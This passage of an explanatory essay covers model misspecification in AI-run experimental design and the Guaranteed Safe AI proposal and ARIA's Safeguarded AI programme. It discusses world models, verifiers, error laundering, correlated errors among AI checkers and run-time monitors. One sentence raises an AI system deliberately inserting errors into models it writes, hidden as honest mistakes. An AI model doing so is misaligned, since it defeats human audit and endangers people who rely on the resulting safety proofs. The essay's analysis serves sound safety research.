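The best experiment also depends on which system will use the result. In the enzyme test, the language model that forecast rates directly did slightly better with experiments it had chosen itself than with those MDA chose. An experiment that separates two formulas may not be a helpful example for a system that uses no formula.

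### What the chosen experiments can refute

The philosopher Karl Popper held that science advances by trying to refute its theories, and MDA could be described as automating this when it chooses between candidate models. For example, an experiment at a concentration of 1,000 can refute enzyme model B if model A is true. But with two equally likely models, there is only 1 bit of uncertainty, and it is entirely about which of the two is better, not about a third model.

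Suppose heat destroys the enzyme above 45 °C. Neither A nor B includes temperature, so each model's predicted rate is the same at 50 °C as at 20 °C. An experiment at a concentration of 1,000 has an expected gain of 0.9997 bits at either temperature, so the calculation doesn't favor the higher one. Once experiments at 20 °C have made A far more probable than B, every further experiment has an expected gain close to zero, including one at 50 °C that would expose the error.

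If someone heated the enzyme, the reaction would stop and the reading would be near zero. A predicts 9.1 and B predicts 16.7, so both are wrong but A is closer. Bayes' rule would favour A by about 10⁴² to one, even though its prediction would be off by nine standard deviations.

Only the predictive check can reject the whole pool. MDA's check uses the median error, so isolated failures have little effect on it. If 14 readings fit to within 1% and the prediction for the heated one is completely wrong, the median error is still below 1%, and MDA would not start a search for new models. Using the median protects against faulty readings, but as Murphy acknowledges, it can delay the search for new structures after a single informative failure.

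A shared error can also make good data favour the wrong candidate. In a separate test, Murphy compared two explanations of a neuron's recordings, one with an extra current and one without. When the neuron had fewer than about 1,000 channels, their random behaviour produced strong noise, and a calculation that ignored this noise favoured the wrong explanation with high confidence. A calculation that included the noise favoured the right one at every noise level. In the first calculation, both candidates left out the noise, so comparing them could not reveal the error.

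*Modern Bayesian Experimental Design* (2023) warns that a method with a wrong model can get stuck repeating similar experiments and produce a poor dataset, because it accounts for uncertainty within the model but not for doubt about the model itself. *Maximin Robust Bayesian Experimental Design* (2026) explains that an experiment can look highly informative under the assumed model but fail to provide the expected information. It proposes choosing the experiment that does best in the worst case, assuming an imagined opponent can distort the model's predictions by a limited amount. A different method, in *Robust Experimental Design via Generalised Bayesian Inference* (2025), did about as well as the standard one when the model was right and tended to do better when it was wrong.

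These methods make experiments less sensitive to a wrong model, but they do not look for evidence that the model is wrong. *Metrics for Bayesian Optimal Experiment Design under Model Misspecification* (2023) proposes a separate score that favours experiments that would detect modelling failures. A cruder precaution is to reserve part of the budget for untried conditions, even where all the candidates agree, though those experiments will seem wasted if the pool of candidates is sound.

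In the enzyme test, MDA was less exposed to this problem than the heated enzyme example suggests, because temperature was on its list of inputs and the language model could propose laws that included it. The search for the best experiment probably also varies an input by accident when no candidate depends on it. The language model's proposals produced a gain of 39.6 points, which suggests that MDA often recovers from an inadequate pool of candidates. But recovery depends on having the right inputs, and MDA would have no setting to change if the true cause were a contaminant in one bottle.

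### When nobody can run the decisive experiment

The most informative experiment may be too dangerous to run. If A and B describe how a patient's body removes a drug, a concentration of 1,000 could be fatal. With the measurement error assumed here, telling the models apart as well as one reading at 1,000 does would take about 240 million readings at a concentration of 1, but only about 2,500 at 20. Working close to the safety limit therefore reduces the number of readings needed, but someone has to set that limit before knowing which model is right.

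A doctor may not need to tell the models apart if no patient will ever receive a dose at which their predictions differ. Murphy derives a score that values an experiment by how much it should improve the forecasts someone needs, but leaves testing the score to future work. A doctor who uses such a score has to include accidents, such as the stuck pump, among those forecasts.

Sometimes an experimenter can test the dangerous part of a system separately. A biochemist can expose the enzyme to a concentration of 1,000 in a test tube, much as investigators in Louisville heated small samples past the temperature at which the plant's reactor had failed. This distinguishes A from B for the isolated enzyme, but it does not show whether a second enzyme or a failing liver would change the rate in a patient.

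Slow processes allow a similar substitution. To find out whether a plastic pipe will last 50 years, engineers can age it faster by heating it. They then have to assume that the same reactions cause the damage at both temperatures, and every candidate model may share that assumption. Rare events are harder to study. Engineers cannot produce a once-in-a-century flood, however informative it would be, and the river may have changed since earlier floods were recorded.

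A simulator is another substitute. In *LLM Agents Perform Controlled Experiments Using Simulation Models*, Xia, Weyrich and colleagues (2026) let GPT-4o agents experiment on an industrial simulator of how drug crystals form. Asked how to grow larger crystals, GPT-4o on its own suggested cooling the liquid more slowly. The agents compared two cooling rates in the simulator, found larger crystals at the faster one, and recommended cooling faster still. Two specialists rated the system's answers against their own experience.

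The simulator made the advice more specific, and the advice may well be right. But experiments on a simulator can only reveal what follows from its equations, and some of these contain constants fitted to earlier data. A manufacturer could find out whether the advice is right by cooling two real batches at different rates.

Tests on patients have to come after tests in simulation. The US Food and Drug Administration accepted the original version of the diabetes simulator in place of animal trials for testing insulin control methods. The simulator replaces only this stage before human trials, so supervised trials on patients can still reveal errors in it.

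## Safety proofs that rest on AI-written models: the Safeguarded AI proposal

The diabetes simulator replaces only one stage of testing. Guaranteed safe AI is a proposal to rely more heavily on formal models. Before an AI system acts, software would have to use a model of the world to show that the action is safe enough.

Dalrymple and colleagues, who set out the idea in 2024, argue that tests alone cannot give this assurance because nobody can test every situation. They compare AI with bridges. About a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within the decade, and better theory later cut the failure rate to below 0.4% per decade.

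### A model, a specification and a verifier

The proposal has three components. The world model predicts the effects of the AI system's output. The specification formally defines which outcomes are acceptable. The verifier checks the output against both and produces a proof, or at least a limit on the probability of harm.

Suppose an AI system drives a delivery van at 20 metres per second (72 km/h). In the world model, the brakes reduce the speed by 5 metres per second every second. The specification forbids hitting a stationary obstacle. A van that brakes from speed v at rate a travels

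v²/(2a) = 20²/(2 × 5) = 40 metres

so the verifier can prove that a van that starts braking 45 metres from an obstacle stops in time. On ice, the brakes might manage only 1 metre per second every second. The van would then need 200 metres, and would hit the obstacle at about 18 metres per second.

Dalrymple and colleagues grade world models by how much safety each kind would offer if it worked:

| Level | World model |
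|---|---|
| 0 | None, so assumptions about the world stay hidden in the training data |
| 1 | A trained simulator whose workings nobody can read |
| 2 | A machine-learned source of causal models, tested by whether it gives enough weight to models that people have proposed |
| 3 | Causal models, perhaps written by AI, that human experts have fully audited |
| 4 | Models formally verified as sound simplifications of the laws of physics |
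| 5 | None, because the specification must hold in every possible world |

The van could not reach level 5, since some possible worlds have no friction. One system can mix levels, for example by modelling its own sensors more strictly than it models the people around it. The paper suggests that the model allow a range of behaviour for people. The verifier would then have to show that the van is safe whichever way a pedestrian steps.

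Engineers already write such models by hand for aircraft controllers. For more complex settings, Dalrymple and colleagues suggest having language models write probabilistic programs. People could read these programs because the language models learned from human code. Dalrymple and colleagues place the result at level 2, 3 or possibly 4, depending on how thoroughly people audit it. They expect predictive accuracy to be one of the main difficulties. Even a fully audited model of the van could leave out ice if the auditors did not notice the omission.

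### ARIA changes its plan

The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) turned the idea into a £59 million programme called Safeguarded AI, with Dalrymple as its first director. The original plan had three strands. Mathematicians and programmers would build languages and software for world models, specifications and proofs. A non-profit would receive £18 million to develop the machine learning, under strict governance and security requirements. Other teams would apply the results to areas such as energy networks and clinical trials. The programme's funding page now marks the machine-learning strand as cancelled.

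ARIA moved away from that strand in late 2025. According to the *Safeguarded AI* programme page, general AI systems had improved so fast that the agency saw more value in better tools than in specialised AI systems to use them. ARIA redirected the £18 million to the tools, dropped a planned round of funding for physical applications, and made cybersecurity the main focus. Dalrymple became an adviser, and Nora Ammann took over as director.

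Ammann's *Safeguarded AI*, the revised thesis of May 2026, gives a second reason for the change. The programme had hoped for international agreement that powerful AI should act only through a verifying "gatekeeper", but this had become less likely. The programme now aims to let many AI agents write formal models and proofs while a small human team directs and audits them. ARIA will therefore depend on AI systems it did not train. Ammann lists how much these systems can help as an open question, because the answer depends on how reliable and well aligned they are.

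Ammann expects that as AI takes over the search for proofs, trust in the results will rest mainly on the specifications and assumptions, which people will have to audit carefully. Scientific models, such as those of epidemics or the climate, involve uncertain causes and mixed evidence, so they may require "shifting the verification target from correctness to consistency", a more modest goal.

The thesis does not define consistency, but an example shows what the change could mean. Suppose one part of an epidemic model uses a hospitalization rate of 2% for infected people and another part uses 5%. A consistency check could find the contradiction even if the true rate were unknown. If both parts used 2% and the true rate was 5%, the check would not detect the error. Consistency is a realistic target because nobody can prove an epidemic model correct, but a model that passes the check could still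 be badly wrong.

### How a mistake gains authority

Error laundering happens when a mistake in a model gains the authority of a proof or formal document because readers can no longer see where the mistake came from. Suppose an AI system takes the van's braking rate from tests on dry roads. The verifier proves that the van stops in time, a company reports that it has "proved" the van safe, and a city official approves it for winter deliveries. Nobody has lied and every step of the proof is valid, but the proof assumes the van brakes as well in winter as it does on dry roads.

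This can begin when one AI system writes the simulator, the specification and the tests. If it overlooks ice, the simulator has a single braking rate, the specification does not mention the road surface, and the tests check the stopping distance only on a dry road. Researchers have observed part of this sequence. In Aguilar Martín's experiments, nine of the game programs reproduced every recorded move even though they lacked a rule that their instructions had left out. There seems to be no documented case in which such an omission went undetected through a formal proof and led to an accident.

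Sources can also repeat a shared mistake. In *Probing the Improbable* (2008), Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg give the example of human chromosomes, which biologists counted as 48 for more than 30 years before correcting the number to 46. Software that built a model from papers of that period would have found wide agreement on 48, and a score that rises with repetition, like INDRA's belief score, would have made the number look well supported.

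Assumptions often disappear when someone copies or summarises a result. At the Louisville plant, no document explained the older design behind the relief system. The introduction to the LLM-SRBench paper reported the best score from one field as the score for the whole set of invented problems. A formal model has an advantage because its assumptions stay in the file. But Ammann wants organisations to share verified components, so that a regulator could accept a company's safety case or one team could build on another's work. The planned database would accept a theorem only with a proof, which makes the theorem true if the proof checker and the axioms are sound. People who use the theorem may forget that it depends on the axioms.

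Finally, reviewers may defer to a document because it is formal. Experiments by Xu and colleagues provide some evidence of this in language models, which repaired fewer flawed programs when told that the programs had passed their tests. The effect is plausible in human reviewers of machine-checked proofs, but the evidence is thinner. The RHIC, a particle collider in New York State, ran for five years on a safety report with a flaw that its experts had missed. This shows that a flawed technical argument can survive review, but the reviewers may have missed the flaw for reasons unrelated to deference.

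An AI system that writes models could also insert an error deliberately, and the person checking the models might not be able to tell it from an honest mistake.

### When the proof is stronger than the model

Ord and colleagues give a way to calculate how much a possible error matters. Let X be the harm and A the event that the safety argument is sound. Then

P(X) = P(X | A) · P(A) + P(X | not A) · P(not A)

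A safety report normally gives only P(X | A), the risk if the argument is sound. Suppose a proof puts this at one in a million. There is a 1% chance that the model is wrong, and a 10% chance of harm if it is. The total is

0.000001 × 0.99 + 0.1 × 0.01 ≈ 0.001

or about one in a thousand, a thousand times the proved risk. The table shows how the total responds to different improvements.

| Proved risk | Chance the model is wrong | Chance of harm if it is | Total risk |
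|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in a million | 1% | 10% | about 1 in 1,000 |
| 1 in a billion | 1% | 10% | about 1 in 1,000 |
| 1 in a million | 0.1% | 10% | about 1 in 10,000 |
| 1 in a million | 1% | 1% | about 1 in 10,000 |

Making the proof a thousand times stronger barely reduces the risk, while a better model, or a system that does less damage when its model fails, reduces it tenfold.

Nobody knows the two extra probabilities, but Ord and colleagues argue that crude estimates are enough to show the problem. They cite an estimate that journals would retract between 0.1% and 1% of papers if all papers received as much scrutiny as those in leading journals, and many flawed papers are never retracted. Uncertainty could in principle lower a risk estimate as well as raise it, but when the reported risk is one in a billion, almost any plausible risk under a flawed argument will be higher.

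Some people feared that the collider could create "strange matter", which would convert the Earth into more of itself. An influential analysis used an argument of about 30 steps to put the risk below two in a billion per year of operation. Ord and colleagues calculate that if each step had a one in 10,000 chance of error, the whole argument would have a 0.3% chance of being flawed, which is far larger than the risk it reported.

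Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom later found a subtle flaw in the report, which had treated the Earth's long survival as evidence that such disasters are rare. People could only ever observe a planet that had survived. After correcting for this, Tegmark and Bostrom estimated the risk at below one in a trillion per year. In this case the corrected estimate was lower than the original, but it depends on further models that could also be wrong.

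A computer-checked proof can nearly eliminate calculation errors in a safety argument. Ord and colleagues divide such an argument into a theory, a model based on the theory, and calculations with the model. If the theory has a 0.1% chance of being inadequate, and the model and the calculations each have a 1% chance of being flawed, the argument has about a 2.1% chance of containing a flaw. Without the calculation errors, the chance is about 1.1%.

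Experts have made serious errors in the other two parts. In the nineteenth century, Lord Kelvin calculated from the flow of heat that the Earth was 20 to 40 million years old. Like the model of the heated tank, his calculation left out a source of heat, radioactivity, which physicists had not yet discovered. The designers of the 1954 Castle Bravo nuclear test knew the relevant physics, but their model left out the contribution of one form of lithium. They predicted an explosion of 4 to 8 megatons, but it reached 15, and the fallout killed a Japanese fisherman.

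### Two checkers, one mistake

One remedy is to have several AI systems build or check the model separately. Dalrymple and colleagues point out that if two components fail independently, each with probability 1/n, both fail with probability 1/n². For example, two models that each had an independent 1% chance of being wrong would both be wrong only once in 10,000 times. In the example above, the total risk would fall to about one in 90,000.

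Programmers have tried this with software since the late 1970s, under the name N-version programming. Several teams each write a program from the same specification, and the system uses the answer that most of the programs give. Writing every program several times was expensive, but Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming* (2026) reports that cheap AI-written code has led people to experiment with it again.

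*An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) reports the best-known test of the method. Twenty-seven students at two American universities each wrote a program for a simplified anti-missile system, working alone from the same specification. Each program had to pass 200 tests before entering the experiment. The researchers then ran all 27 on a million random cases and compared the results with those of a program they trusted.

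Six of the programs never failed, and even the worst was right 99% of the time. If their failures had been independent, two or more programs would have failed on the same case about 126 times, but this happened 1,255 times. One program failed 2,297 times and another, from the other university, failed 936 times. If their failures had been independent, these two would have failed on about two of the same cases, but they failed together on 325.

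Some of the shared mistakes came from the problem itself. For example, the programs had to decide whether three points lay on a straight line. One way is to measure the angle at one of the points, which can be 0° or 180° when the points are in line, but more than one student forgot the 180° case. Knight and Leveson judged that none of the common faults came from the specification, which earlier researchers had used and corrected. In ordinary projects, mistakes in the specification would add to the shared errors.

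Extra versions can still be useful. In the experiment, at most eight of the 27 programs failed on any one case, so a majority vote of all 27 would have been right every time. Knight and Leveson concluded only that such systems may be less reliable than the assumption of independence predicts, and that their result might not extend to other programs. Supporters of the method criticised the study, and the two researchers defended it in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*. Butler and Finelli argue in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that failures in the most critical systems must be so rare that no experiment could establish that they are independent.

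Language models share mistakes too. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) looked at multiple-choice questions that two models had both answered wrongly. In results from 71 models, the two chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% for random choice. In results from 349 models, the figures were 42% and 13%. Models from the same company, or with the same underlying design, agreed more often. More accurate models also shared more errors, even when they came from different companies.

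Part of this agreement may come from questions with one especially tempting wrong answer, or from errors in the answer key, where good models could agree on a correct answer that was marked wrong. But modelling also has tempting wrong answers. Kim and colleagues also found that a model grading others overrated those less accurate than itself, because it accepted the wrong answers it shared with them.

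*Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, by Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), comes closer to the situation of two checkers reviewing one formal model. The researchers asked pairs of language models, drawn from 15, to judge the same statements. If the models accept false statements at rates p₁ and p₂, and ρ is the correlation between their errors, the rate at which both accept the same false statement is

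p₁p₂ + ρ · √(p₁(1 − p₁)) · √(p₂(1 − p₂))

The average correlation for text answers was 0.25. If two world models each had a 1% chance of being wrong and their errors had that correlation, both would be wrong about 0.26% of the time, 26 times as often as if their errors were independent. The total risk in the earlier example would be about one in 4,000, so a second checker would reduce the risk fourfold instead of ninetyfold. This is only an illustration, because errors in judging short statements may overlap more or less than errors in modelling a power grid.

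Choosing models from different companies did little to reduce the errors they shared. Gorbett and colleagues compared pairs within and across model families, using probes, simple programs that read a model's judgement from its internal activity. With one kind of probe, mixing families lowered the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false statements that both models accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another kind, that share rose from 8.4% to 8.9%. The researchers also cite a finding that nine leading models acting as judges provide about as much independent information as two.

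The same study tested a consistency check by having each model judge pairs of opposite statements, such as "61 is less than 72" and "61 is more than 72". A model that accepts both must be wrong about one, so the check can detect an error without anyone knowing the right answer. It misses the error when a model accepts the false statement and rejects the true one, because those answers are consistent. After the researchers corrected for the models' tendency to say yes, contradictions revealed between 30% and 78% of the shared errors in text answers. Training a system to be consistent can weaken this check, because the errors that remain produce no contradiction.

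### Whether a cautious model is enough

In 2024, Andrew Dickson published *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, a detailed critique of the proposal and related work. Dickson first objects that a proof concerns symbols, not the world. Engineers at NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory verified software for the lander that put the Perseverance rover on Mars in 2021. Their proof ruled out certain faults in the code but did not cover the landing. Dickson cites an analysis that attributes about a fifth of the risk to a Mars mission to programming and software failures, so perfect software would still leave about four fifths of that risk.

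Dickson also doubts that anyone can model the most serious threats. To prove that a DNA sequence is harmless, one might have to simulate its effects on a human body, which has about 36 trillion cells. In 2022, an advanced simulation covered 20 minutes in the life of one very simple cell. Simulating a human body would also require accurate starting data, and mapping one millionth of a human brain took Google researchers years and produced 1.4 petabytes. In the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Zac Hatfield-Dodds also says that the biology required is far beyond what scientists know.

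A co-author of the 2024 paper answered both critics in *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, mainly arguing that a model can be reliable without being exact. For example, a model might leave a temperature uncertain but guarantee that the temperature stays below 50 degrees. Such a model is called a sound over-approximation because it allows everything the real system can do and perhaps more. For a virus, the co-author suggests checking whether any of its proteins could help it enter a human cell. This check requires modelling only a tiny patch of cell surface, but it would also reject some useful gene therapies. The co-author accepts that the wider defence system built around the check is too hard for current technology.

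This answers Dickson's demand for a simulated body, but it supports a narrower claim because it checks for less. A sequence that produces a poison could harm people without helping a virus enter a cell. Dickson mentions that someone could insert a harmful sequence directly into human DNA.

A more cautious model can make the van less useful. If the model allows any braking rate down to 1 metre per second every second, the proof covers ice, but the van has to start braking 200 metres from an obstacle, so it would hardly move in a city. Alternatively, it could drive at 9 metres per second (about 32 km/h) and stop within 41 metres even on ice. That guarantee is useful, and the lower speed is acceptable. The guarantee still fails if the brakes fail, and the modeller has to think of that before choosing the range of braking rates.

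Some critics doubt that useful bounds of this kind exist for harder problems. One commenter on *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* called the claim "risible". Another comment on the essay raises the question of how anyone could write a sound over-approximation of human psychology. A pedestrian has a top speed, but it is hard to think of a similar limit on what a clever AI system could persuade someone to do. The co-author largely concedes this point and does not recommend the approach for making chatbots safe. The approach suits areas with solid science and little chaos, such as electrical grids and supply chains.

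### Catching the error afterwards

Defenders accept that a model may be wrong, so they add a run-time monitor, like the thermometer that could have exposed the reaction missing from the heated tank's model. If the readings diverge from the model's predictions, a simpler backup controller takes over. Dalrymple and colleagues note that just switching the system off may be dangerous, as it would be for a car in traffic. A system can also be permitted to run only for a limited time, after which it must pass verification again or move to a safe state.

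The commenter who doubted the bounds supports monitoring but thinks a real guarantee would make it pointless. Monitoring is still useful with a guarantee, because the van is guaranteed to be safe if the model is right, and the monitor tests whether the model is right. But the objection is partly right, because the need for a monitor shows that "guaranteed" is a stronger word than the evidence supports.

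The backup can share the main system's mistake. In one design that the co-author describes, the verifier only has to prove, a few steps ahead, that the backup could still rescue the system, not that the advanced controller is always safe. For the van, this means proving that there is room to stop, which the verifier calculates from the same braking rate. On ice, it would approve a position from which no controller could stop the van. A monitor could expose the error in time if it measured the road's grip during gentle braking rather than waiting for an emergency. If monitoring and backup together prevented nine tenths of the harm from a wrong model, the total risk in the earlier example would fall to one in 10,000.

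Human audit comes before any of this. The co-author wants AI systems to help experts write models that people can read in full, and to search for surprising consequences and counterexamples. Fully automating world modelling, in the co-author's view, would expose people to the AI's mistakes. Ammann's programme funds tools for this kind of review. An auditor who saw a single braking rate in the van's model might well ask about ice. Finding an omission that leaves no trace in the code is harder, and the experts who reviewed the collider's safety report had every reason to be careful. Volume is also a problem, since a small team would have to review what many agents produce.

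Competing models help most when they rely on different evidence. Ord and colleagues praise a 2008 study of whether the Large Hadron Collider could create dangerous black holes. Its first argument was that such black holes would quickly evaporate. If they did not, they would probably carry an electric charge, and charged ones produced by cosmic rays would have become trapped in the Earth or the stars long ago. If they also had no charge, the most dangerous kinds would already have destroyed dense stars that astronomers can still see. A mistake in the theory of evaporation would not affect the observations of those stars. Two language models trained on the same textbooks offer much less protection. Ord and colleagues also recommend a "red team" to argue that the danger is real.

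Dickson thought the modelling was the hardest part, and predicted in 2024 that AI would not give major help with it until AI was superintelligent, which would be too late. AI systems have since written useful simulators, statistical programs and candidate laws, so help has come earlier than Dickson predicted. But they still often get the mechanism wrong, as GPT-6 Astra did on about half of the core problems in MechBench.

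Another objection is that a proof may describe a different machine from the one in use, which could have a hidden flaw or a faulty part. The co-author suggests using cryptography to tie a proof to a particular system, along with tamper-resistant hardware. Ammann's thesis treats the problem as unsolved.

The defenders' most general argument is that every approach to safety relies on assumptions about the world, and a formal model at least makes them explicit. This is a strong argument, because a regulator can find the number 5 in the van's model and ask where it came from, while a neural network trained on dry roads contains no such number. Dalrymple and colleagues add that if nobody can model a system well enough to prove it safe, then probably nobody can ensure its safety by other means. That goes too far, because people make many things safer through trials and gradual improvement without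 a complete model. Explicit assumptions also protect people only if someone reads them. If officials trust a formal proof more than they would trust a test report, the same error could do more damage.

The two sides come closest to agreeing on software, where the world model can be small because it has to describe only a program's inputs and what an attacker can do, without a theory of the human body. Hatfield-Dodds broadly supports using AI to write verified software, though not as a substitute for other safety work. In a DARPA programme, formally verified components withstood sustained attacks by testers on real systems, including a helicopter with people on board.

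Even so, Dalrymple and colleagues note that attackers have broken into verified systems by exploiting physical properties of the hardware, which the proofs did not cover. In its current funding call, ARIA asks teams to state their assumptions about attackers alongside their proofs. A separate team will then try to break each verified system, which can test the assumptions as well as the code.
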